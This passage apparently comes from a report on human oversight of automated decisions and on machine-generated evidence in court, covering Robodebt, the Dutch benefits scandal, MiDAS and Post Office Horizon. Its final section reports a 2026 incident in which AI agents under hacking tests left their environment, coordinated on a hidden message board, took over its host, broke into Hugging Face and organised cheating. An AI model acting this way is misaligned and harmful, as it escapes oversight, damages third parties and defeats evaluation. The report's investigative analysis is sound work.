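| Knowledge of the subject and of the software's usual faults | Staff cannot tell a plausible mistake from a correct result |
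| The underlying evidence | Staff can only check whether a summary sounds reasonable |
| Authority to overrule the software without being penalised | Staff notice mistakes and let them stand |
| A record of how often reviewers overrule it, and how often they are right | Nobody knows whether the review catches anything |

Officials can easily lose access to the evidence gradually. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems to the ministers who decided which papers reached China's emperors. An official may keep the right to sign while software selects the documents, summarises them and drafts the decision. Approving a polished draft then takes much less work than reconstructing the evidence behind it. Niu's argument rests mainly on historical analogy, but the risk is real for a regulator whose software both finds a fault and writes the case summary.

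The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 automated decisions and overrule 50. The software was wrong 50 times in the first office and 300 times in the second, and the reviewers caught 45 mistakes in each. Both offices have an overrule rate of 5 percent, but the reviewers caught 90 percent of the mistakes in the first and 15 percent in the second. An authority can find out which kind of office it has by asking other officials to decide a random sample of the cases without seeing the software's answer.

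### Experiments on over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid on the same events.

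Experts make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Experience helped a lot, but wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced radiologists in many cases they would probably have got right alone.

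Officials don't always trust a machine more than a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. In one, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Civil servants did not show this pattern in a later experiment, possibly because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently made them more alert to discrimination.

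Making reviewers form their own view first can reduce over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people were less likely to accept wrong AI advice under such measures than when simply shown an explanation, although they liked the measures less. An official reviewing an automated audit could read a transcript and write down a judgement before seeing the judge model's score.

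### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on how much a person earned each fortnight. The scheme's software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period those records covered, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The department asked people to explain such differences, and if they didn't, the software's figure could become a debt. According to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023), the scheme's online phase involved "no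 meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

Several people could have stopped the Robodebt scheme before it began. In 2014 the department that designed it compared debts calculated by averaging income with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers at a second department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that officials would not change how they assessed income.

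Once the scheme was running, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing such tribunal decisions and telling senior officials about the important ones. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality were apparent, but the government took almost three more years to do so. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 report from a Senate inquiry, notes that averaging ended only after the courts intervened.

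The people affected also needed evidence that only the government had. In 2021 they settled for A$112 million, on top of refunds, and the judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Based on these, the claimants alleged deliberate or reckless misuse of public office. That claim never went to trial, but the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million in June.

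### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they had nothing specific to check.

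The model caused only part of the harm. The tax administration also investigated whole groups of parents as suspected fraudsters. It interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit for a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros each.

People reviewed these decisions at every level and mostly let them stand. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called for compensation for more than 200 families, and an adviser inside the tax administration reached a similar conclusion, but the administration followed neither recommendation at the time. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019.

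Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament eventually forced the authorities to respond. A parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the tax administration, the legislature and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, software that looked for fraud by comparing claimants' records with information from employers. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court ruling, sets out what the claimants alleged. When the software found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the software could automatically make a finding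 of fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings. The software had made 40,195 of them without staff involvement, and 85 percent of those were wrong. Staff had some involvement in the other 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in error rates does not show how much the staff helped. Even with staff involved, though, the error rate was too high for the agency to have had a working system of review.

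The agency's managers could have stopped MiDAS by checking a sample of its early findings. Claimants had trouble alerting them because the agency left most calls to its phone line unanswered, as Michigan's Auditor General found in 2016. In 2015, after claimants sued in federal court, the agency stopped letting the software decide alone. That October, the US Department of Labor reminded states that a computer match was not enough to establish fraud. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

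### Lessons for automated audits

In Australia and Michigan, the authorities treated a mismatch between two records as proof unless the person could explain it. Few people still have payslips from years earlier, so the authorities could win a case without good evidence. British sub-postmasters had a similar problem when the Post Office's Horizon software showed money missing from their branches.

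An automated audit can also justify asking for an explanation when it doesn't prove wrongdoing. An AI company is much better placed to give one than a welfare claimant, because it has logs, engineers and lawyers, and already has a legal right to be heard. A regulator can therefore reasonably require it to explain a suspicious result. A rejected job applicant has none of these advantages. If an audit finds that a hiring model disadvantages women, the employer should have to show why it rejected a particular woman, because only the employer has the records.

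A notice is useful only if it reaches the people affected and includes enough detail for them to reply. A letter stating only that "our system found a discrepancy" gives someone almost nothing to dispute. The notice should identify the records, the period and the calculation. With those details, the person in the Robodebt example could have quickly seen the mistake.

After a successful challenge, an authority should also look for the same mistake in every similar case, including those that nobody has contested. The Australian tribunal corrected the debts of people who appealed, but everyone else still had to pay. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions, and that the government open its rules and algorithms to independent experts. According to Services Australia, the government accepted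 all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

### Rights in force

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

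A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If an employer relies just as heavily on a vendor's scores to reject applicants, the vendor may be making automated decisions too.

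In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the procedure had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome may be. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the relevant authority or court, which decides how much the person can see.

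For a woman in the invented hiring case, that could mean learning that she would have passed if she had marked herself as available for night shifts. She could then object that nine out of ten shifts are during the day. She would still not know that the model had rejected other women for the same reason. An audit reveals that pattern but doesn't explain her case, so she needs both the explanation and the audit.

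Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions people make with the system's help. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where no other EU law already provides the right. Few people are likely to be able to use it before the main rules on high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027. Those rules also require people who oversee such systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

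The UK now permits fully automated decisions in more cases than the EU does. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most of them if people can find out about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

The US Constitution requires the government to follow due process before it takes away someone's liberty or property, which includes many welfare benefits. Karanicolas lists the main elements as an impartial decision-maker, reasons, notice and an opportunity to be heard. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the amount of process required depends on what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much another safeguard would help and what that safeguard would cost the government. A high rate of false flags is therefore a legal argument for a fuller hearing.

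These rights may do little for people who cannot get a lawyer. Karanicolas describes how automated systems drastically cut home care for disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho, and how officials ignored complaints until legal aid and civil liberties groups sued. Also, constitutional due process generally binds only the government, so a warehouse worker whom a private employer rejects based on a model's output has to rely on discrimination law or another statute.

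### Review without evidence

A law can require human review even if nobody knows whether the review works. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a July study by someone who works for New York's courts, examined the rules and guidance on AI for the state's lawyers, judges and court staff. These documents repeatedly call for evidence such as error rates and independent tests for particular legal tasks, but almost none of that evidence exists for generative AI.

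Institutions write policies, run private trials, train staff, and require checklists, approvals and human review. The court system's technology division approves AI tools, but its approval means only that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for a particular legal task. In a Mississippi case, a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI.

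Williams also explains why careful reading misses some mistakes. A reviewer can look up a suspicious citation and find that the case doesn't exist. But if the software left out an important case, nothing in the draft shows the omission, and the reviewer has to redo the research to find it. Reviewers of automated audits have the same difficulty with faults that the auditor model never reported.

Document search is one area of legal work with good evidence. When software searches a fixed collection for relevant documents, experts can check a sample and estimate how many the software missed. Courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. Audits with planted faults are similar because someone knows the right answers. An authority could also use these audits to test its reviewers, by mixing a few findings it knows to be false into their ordinary work and counting how many they reject.

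Williams studied documents from one state and did not observe how people review AI output in practice, so some reviewers may do better than the rules suggest. But the burden of checking falls on people with few means to do it. Under a model rule that New York judges can adopt, people without a lawyer must review AI-assisted filings as carefully as lawyers do, and may face sanctions if they don't.

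### Is a person worth the delay?

The main objection to human review is that it is slow and can make decisions worse. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits of automation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to help where people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better. The experiments used older systems, and stronger AI will probably be better than people at more tasks.

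This is a good argument against having a person glance at every output. If software makes fewer measured errors than tired staff when reading transcripts, an authority should use the software and have its staff check samples.

But accuracy at a task doesn't help if the task is wrong. Robodebt's software could have done its arithmetic perfectly and still produced unlawful debts, because the law required calculations based on what people had earned in each fortnight, and the software calculated something else. Someone had to notice this, and someone had to answer for using the software anyway. A model cannot be held to account by a parliamentary committee or by dismissal, so if no official is responsible for a decision, a person who has been wrongly accused has nobody to question.

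Review may also take less work than its opponents suggest. If Michigan's staff had spent half an hour on each of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made without human involvement, they would have needed about 20,000 hours, or six people working full-time for two years. At two hours each, they would have needed 24 people over the same period. Either workload is small compared with the benefit of avoiding roughly 34,000 false findings of fraud, provided the reviewers could see the evidence and had the authority to reject a finding.

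Authorities can save time by reviewing harmful decisions more closely than helpful ones. Software could approve a benefit or close a weak audit finding by itself, with staff checking a sample of these decisions. Before an authority takes someone's money, accuses them of fraud or orders a company to withdraw a model, a named official should examine the evidence and sign the reasons. A senior official should also sign the decision to use the software and renew it each year, after seeing how often the software and its reviewers were wrong.

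## Using machine-generated findings in court

A court may have to examine an automated audit when a company appeals against an order, or when someone harmed by an AI system sues. Suppose the invented hiring model rejects a woman, and she sues the employer in a US federal court and offers the audit report as evidence. The judge has to decide whether the report is authentic, meaning it is what the woman says it is, and whether its method is reliable. The employer will want to question someone about the report. If the judge admits it, the jury decides how much weight it deserves.

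### Authenticity

Authenticity is usually the easiest of these to establish. The applicant needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the files came from the audit. The auditor can testify to this, or sign a certificate stating that the copy's hash matches the original's.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), a party can also authenticate evidence by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The judge applies the same low threshold as for other questions of authenticity, although the wording sounds like a test of reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, shows that courts confuse authenticity with reliability. It found 19 federal opinions since 2020 that discussed the rule. In one, a Mississippi court rejected certificates for a UPS truck's tracking data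 because they did not address the system's accuracy. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of the 19 cases.

### Rule 702's four conditions

Rule 702 sets a higher standard for expert witnesses. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, federal judges have checked an expert's methods before the jury hears the opinion. The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's four conditions. The table applies them to the hiring audit, with the audit firm's director as the expert.

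| Condition | The applicant's case | The employer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury | Jurors could not analyse thousands of the model's answers themselves | The CVs are invented, and the lawsuit concerns real applicants |
| The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | The firm tested 10,000 pairs of CVs | The vendor changed the model a month later |
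| The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods | Researchers have long used matched pairs to detect discrimination | Nobody measured how often the auditor model writes pairs that don't match |
| The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case | The firm kept every CV and answer, so others can check them | In 2,000 pairs, only the woman had a gap in her employment |

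The employment gaps are a problem under the last condition. Comparing matched pairs is a sound method, but some of the pairs did not match. The judge could exclude the original report but let the director testify about the other 8,000 pairs, in which the model still passed more men than women. The director would have to explain how the firm found the bad pairs and why it trusts the rest, and could not just say that the software checked them.

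An open-ended audit would have more trouble meeting the third condition. If Petri's judge model gives a conversation 9 out of 10 for deception, the transcript is good evidence of what the model under test wrote, but the score is an opinion. An expert defending that score would need a clear definition of deception and measured error rates for the judge model. *Daubert* lists the known or potential error rate among the factors a court may consider. A party without those measurements would do better to show the jury the transcript and have a human expert interpret it.

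The employer can cross-examine the director about how the firm chose its tests and which results it discarded, but it can't put the auditor model under oath. *Machine Testimony*, by Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth, describes courts treating machine output as hearsay, as physical evidence or as part of a human expert's method. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth argues that the rules give people too few ways to challenge sources whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. Letting the employer run the auditor model on new cases and show the jury its mistakes is a partial substitute for cross-examining it.

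The Constitution also gives criminal defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court restricted prosecutors' use of one forensic expert to present an absent analyst's findings. If an audit firm's employee wrote up a finding for a prosecution, the prosecutor might therefore have to call that employee instead of the director. Federal appeals courts have generally held that a machine's own output is not a witness's statement, so this right may not help a defendant challenge the software.

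### Proposed Rule 707

An applicant without an expert might have a paralegal run a commercial audit tool that prints "this model discriminates against women". The paralegal would testify only to having run the tool. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, acknowledges that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such evidence. A party could therefore avoid the rule's four conditions by not calling an expert.

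The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it would have to meet Rule 702's conditions, even when no expert presented it. The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee had received 59 written comments by February 2026. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it.

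Many critics thought the rule was too broad. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Daniel Capra, the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, replied in a summary for the committee that the rule would not cover such examples because they are not expert testimony.

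Capra's reading fits the text, but parties could still spend money arguing about where expert testimony begins. A federal public defender told the committee that software makes no inference when it copies a phone's contents, but does when it uses them to identify the owner's closest associates. An audit contains both copies, such as a log of the hiring model's answers, and inferences, such as a statement that the model discriminates.

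The Justice Department warned that parties might have to pay for two experts, one to vouch for the AI tool and another to interpret its output. It also expected parties to litigate strategically, because a ruling on one tool could affect later cases. Roth, who had the original idea for the rule, answered that courts already deal with these disputes whenever a human expert relies on software. The cost could still be prohibitive for a job applicant whose claim is worth less than an expert's fee. But the rule would also protect her if the employer offered a printout as evidence that its model was fair.

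The Justice Department doubted that the rule was needed. It knew of only "a handful of anecdotal cases" and argued that judges could already require an expert. Federal defenders said such evidence was already appearing in their cases. Both accounts could be true if such evidence is rare across the federal courts but more common in criminal cases, where many defendants can't afford an expert to contest it.

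Other critics objected that the proposal would make it too easy to use AI without an expert. Roth replied that courts can already admit such evidence, and that the rule would only add a requirement. The Center for Democracy and Technology argued that Rule 702 was the wrong model because an AI system's reliability depends on different factors than a human expert's, such as the quality of its training data.

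In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated. A party would have to give notice before using such evidence and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation studies. A draft note would direct judges to consider, among other things:

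- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions
- what records the system keeps and whether others can reproduce its output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access to it

A study such as *AuditBench* could help validate an auditor model, but a detection rate for faults planted in an open model is weak evidence of how well the same software finds bias in a commercial hiring tool.

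The committee chose to study the rule further rather than seek comments on the new draft, and its parent body, the Standing Committee, took no action on it in June. Proskauer describes this as sending the rule back for revision. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants, describes an October symposium on whether Rule 707 and a separate rule on deepfakes were necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee does not appear to have formally abandoned Rule 707, but the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

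### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't question the speaker. Under the federal rules, only a person can make such a statement. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). In an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*, he proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then use the exceptions to the hearsay rule to decide which of these statements to admit.

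In the hiring audit, the applicant offers the hiring model's rejections to show what the model did, not to prove that the candidates were unsuitable. The rejections would probably not be hearsay even under Bellin's definition, just as a recording of a threat is not hearsay when a prosecutor uses it to prove that someone made the threat. The firm's written report is already hearsay because people wrote it. Bellin's proposal would mainly affect the software's own conclusions, such as a judge model's classification of an answer as discriminatory.

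Some of those conclusions could qualify for the business records exception, which covers records that an organisation makes routinely and at the time of the events. An employer's monthly automated audit might qualify, while one that the applicant's lawyer commissioned for the lawsuit probably would not, because courts distrust records prepared for litigation. The exception could therefore favour the less reliable audit, since the monthly one might repeat the same error every time and the lawyer's might use a much better method.

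The employer could still argue that its own monthly audit was untrustworthy, and a judge could admit the lawyer's audit under a residual exception for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. In either case, the judge would have to ask about error rates and testing, as under Rule 702. One objection, raised in a post on Pace University's advocacy blog, is that most hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker. For example, one exception covers statements people make under the stress of a startling event, which an AI system does not experience. That objection matters less for audits, which would rely on the exceptions for records.

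Bellin's approach seems well suited to excluding casual statements such as "ChatGPT told me". Rule 702's conditions are more useful for a formal audit because they directly address whether the method works.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

In England, hundreds of people got criminal records after courts accepted computer evidence too readily. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it seemed too burdensome. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

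In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by a Fujitsu subsidiary. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. It also prosecuted sub-postmasters itself for theft, fraud and false accounting.

The presumption meant that defendants needed evidence of a fault in Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records, and it was hard to persuade a court to order disclosure without such evidence. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, sought more disclosure before her 2010 trial without success. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution in such cases had failed to disclose bugs he knew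 about.

More than 900 people were convicted in cases that involved Horizon. After 555 claimants sued the Post Office, the High Court found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a single law in May 2024, and Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards.

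Horizon worked properly most of the time, but that did not make an accusation based on it reliable. Suppose that in a network of 12,000 branches, the software creates a false shortfall at one branch in 1,000 each year, and one sub-postmaster in 1,000 steals. Each cause produces 12 shortfalls, so if all 24 sub-postmasters are accused, half are innocent, even though the software worked at 99.9 percent of branches. Courts needed to know how often a reported shortfall was false, but the presumption that computers work properly meant the Post Office did not have to show this.

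In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the treatment of software-generated evidence in criminal cases. It suggested leaving material that a device only records, such as text messages, out of the reform. The drafters of Rule 707 had trouble with a similar distinction. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) describes one response, an article that applies England's hearsay rule to chatbots' opinions. No replacement for the presumption appears to be in force yet.

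An English prosecutor might therefore argue that a court should presume an auditor model was working properly. This argument would be weak, because a language model can run as designed and still reach a false conclusion. A large AI company could pay experts to make that point, but an ordinary defendant might face the same difficulties as the sub-postmasters.

### Trade secrets

Even when the law lets someone challenge a finding, a company may refuse to reveal how its software works. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing although the developer kept its formula secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits, but they do not help a defendant find an error in the formula.

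An automated audit can involve several companies' secrets. If a job applicant sues over a hiring model, the vendor may want to keep the model secret, the audit firm may want to keep its tests from companies that could train their models to pass them, and a third company may own the auditor model. The applicant could find that nobody in the lawsuit has the right to show her how the software reached its result.

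A judge can deal with some of these conflicts through a protective order, which limits who sees confidential material and what they may do with it. For example, the judge might let each side's outside experts examine the code and test files on a computer with no internet connection. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered this kind of protected access to the source code of a DNA-analysis program that prosecutors wanted to use.

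Access to a program's code can reveal problems that the developer's own account leaves out. In 2016 a federal judge in New York let a defence expert examine the code of a DNA program developed by the city's medical examiner. The expert found that the program discarded some data in ways its users might not know about. The medical examiner's office defended the software. A protective order initially kept much of the analysis secret, which made it harder for defendants in other cases to use. The judge lifted the order in 2017 after the news organisation ProPublica asked her to. Courts should therefore write protective orders that let experts report a serious fault to other affected people without disclosing the code.

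Under Rule 706, a federal judge can also appoint an expert, whom both sides may question. The expert could rerun the audit on the version of the model that rejected the applicant, using new CVs that neither side had seen. This would help an applicant who can't afford a full technical team, although the judge may order the parties to share the cost. It would also give a single expert a lot of influence, so the parties should be able to see the expert's tests and call their own witnesses.

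### Reviewing a regulator's decision

In the applicant's lawsuit, the jury decides for itself whether the employer discriminated. When a company challenges a regulator's order, the court usually checks only whether the regulator had the legal power to act, followed a fair procedure and had enough evidence for its conclusion.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the invented model breaks into other companies' networks. In a civil trial without a jury, the judge would have to rule against the person making that claim. But a judge reviewing a regulator's order might uphold it, because the regulator could reasonably have weighed the same evidence differently. The judge could cancel the order even if the finding was probably true, for example because the regulator hid the 188 runs without a break-in from the provider.

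Courts differ in how closely they check the evidence. US courts often ask whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, and they normally consider only the record the agency had when it decided. EU courts leave regulators some room on complex technical questions but check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and supports the conclusion. They have more power over AI Act fines, because they can change the amount. English courts conducting judicial review do not normally decide the facts again, although some laws give companies a fuller appeal to a tribunal.

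Some penalties require a lawsuit from the start. California's attorney general has to sue to collect a fine under SB 53, so a judge or jury would have to decide the facts unless the company settled.

US agencies don't generally have to apply Rule 702 in their own hearings. An agency could rely on an audit that a trial judge would have excluded, and a court that defers to the agency on technical questions might never discover the mistake. A company that has rerun the tests should submit its results before the agency decides, because the court may refuse to consider them later. Before issuing an order, the agency should have its evaluators show that the audit meets Rule 702's conditions, even where no law requires this.

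## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: who investigated and who could act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate, and it set most of the terms of their work. California, the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to decide what to do under laws poorly suited to the incident.

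### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Only OpenAI had the records for the weeks before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test in which agents are using a message board. On-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop |
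| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the software that hosts the board. They take it offline and add protections |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident has affected OpenAI's data |
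| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity linked to the hacking test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim's announcement. It asked about its own data three days before it realised that its agents were responsible. Staff had seen warning signs at least three times before the attack. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

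The two companies connected their cases by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's platform, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Such a match is strong evidence because neither company controlled the other's records.

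Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. It includes code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's 37-page report is almost all text and omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. They agreed on terms on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's public disclosure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in detail. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They had originally planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about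 the data.

The investigators could try to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended to release them?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What reasoning did they write down?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the hacking test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions to be added. All seven are about the agents or the test, and none covers what OpenAI's staff knew or decided. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fall within those dates, but none of the questions covers why the tests continued. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded the agents' activity in May and their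 attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

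The extra visits let the investigators correct an important mistake. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. On their last visit they received 1,196, from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account would probably have contained that mistake.

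Six days is much less than the weeks Brundage and colleagues expect even for their lowest assurance level, but the transcripts and interviews gave METR a kind of access they associate with the next level up.

### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR states in the report that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

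The text notes that OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators' private report to the company had contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the omitted quotations and marked the paraphrases.

This statement tells readers more than an ordinary redacted report would, because the investigators had seen the missing text and judged whether it mattered. Readers still have to trust that judgement. METR's staff also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They acknowledge that some of their decisions about drafting and redactions were influenced by knowing that a difficult experience could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, but they stand by their conclusions.

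METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of OpenAI's models. METR openly says it needs to stay on good terms with AI companies, which makes the report more credible, but a regulator should not assume that every evaluator in the same position will be as open.

### Using AI to read the evidence

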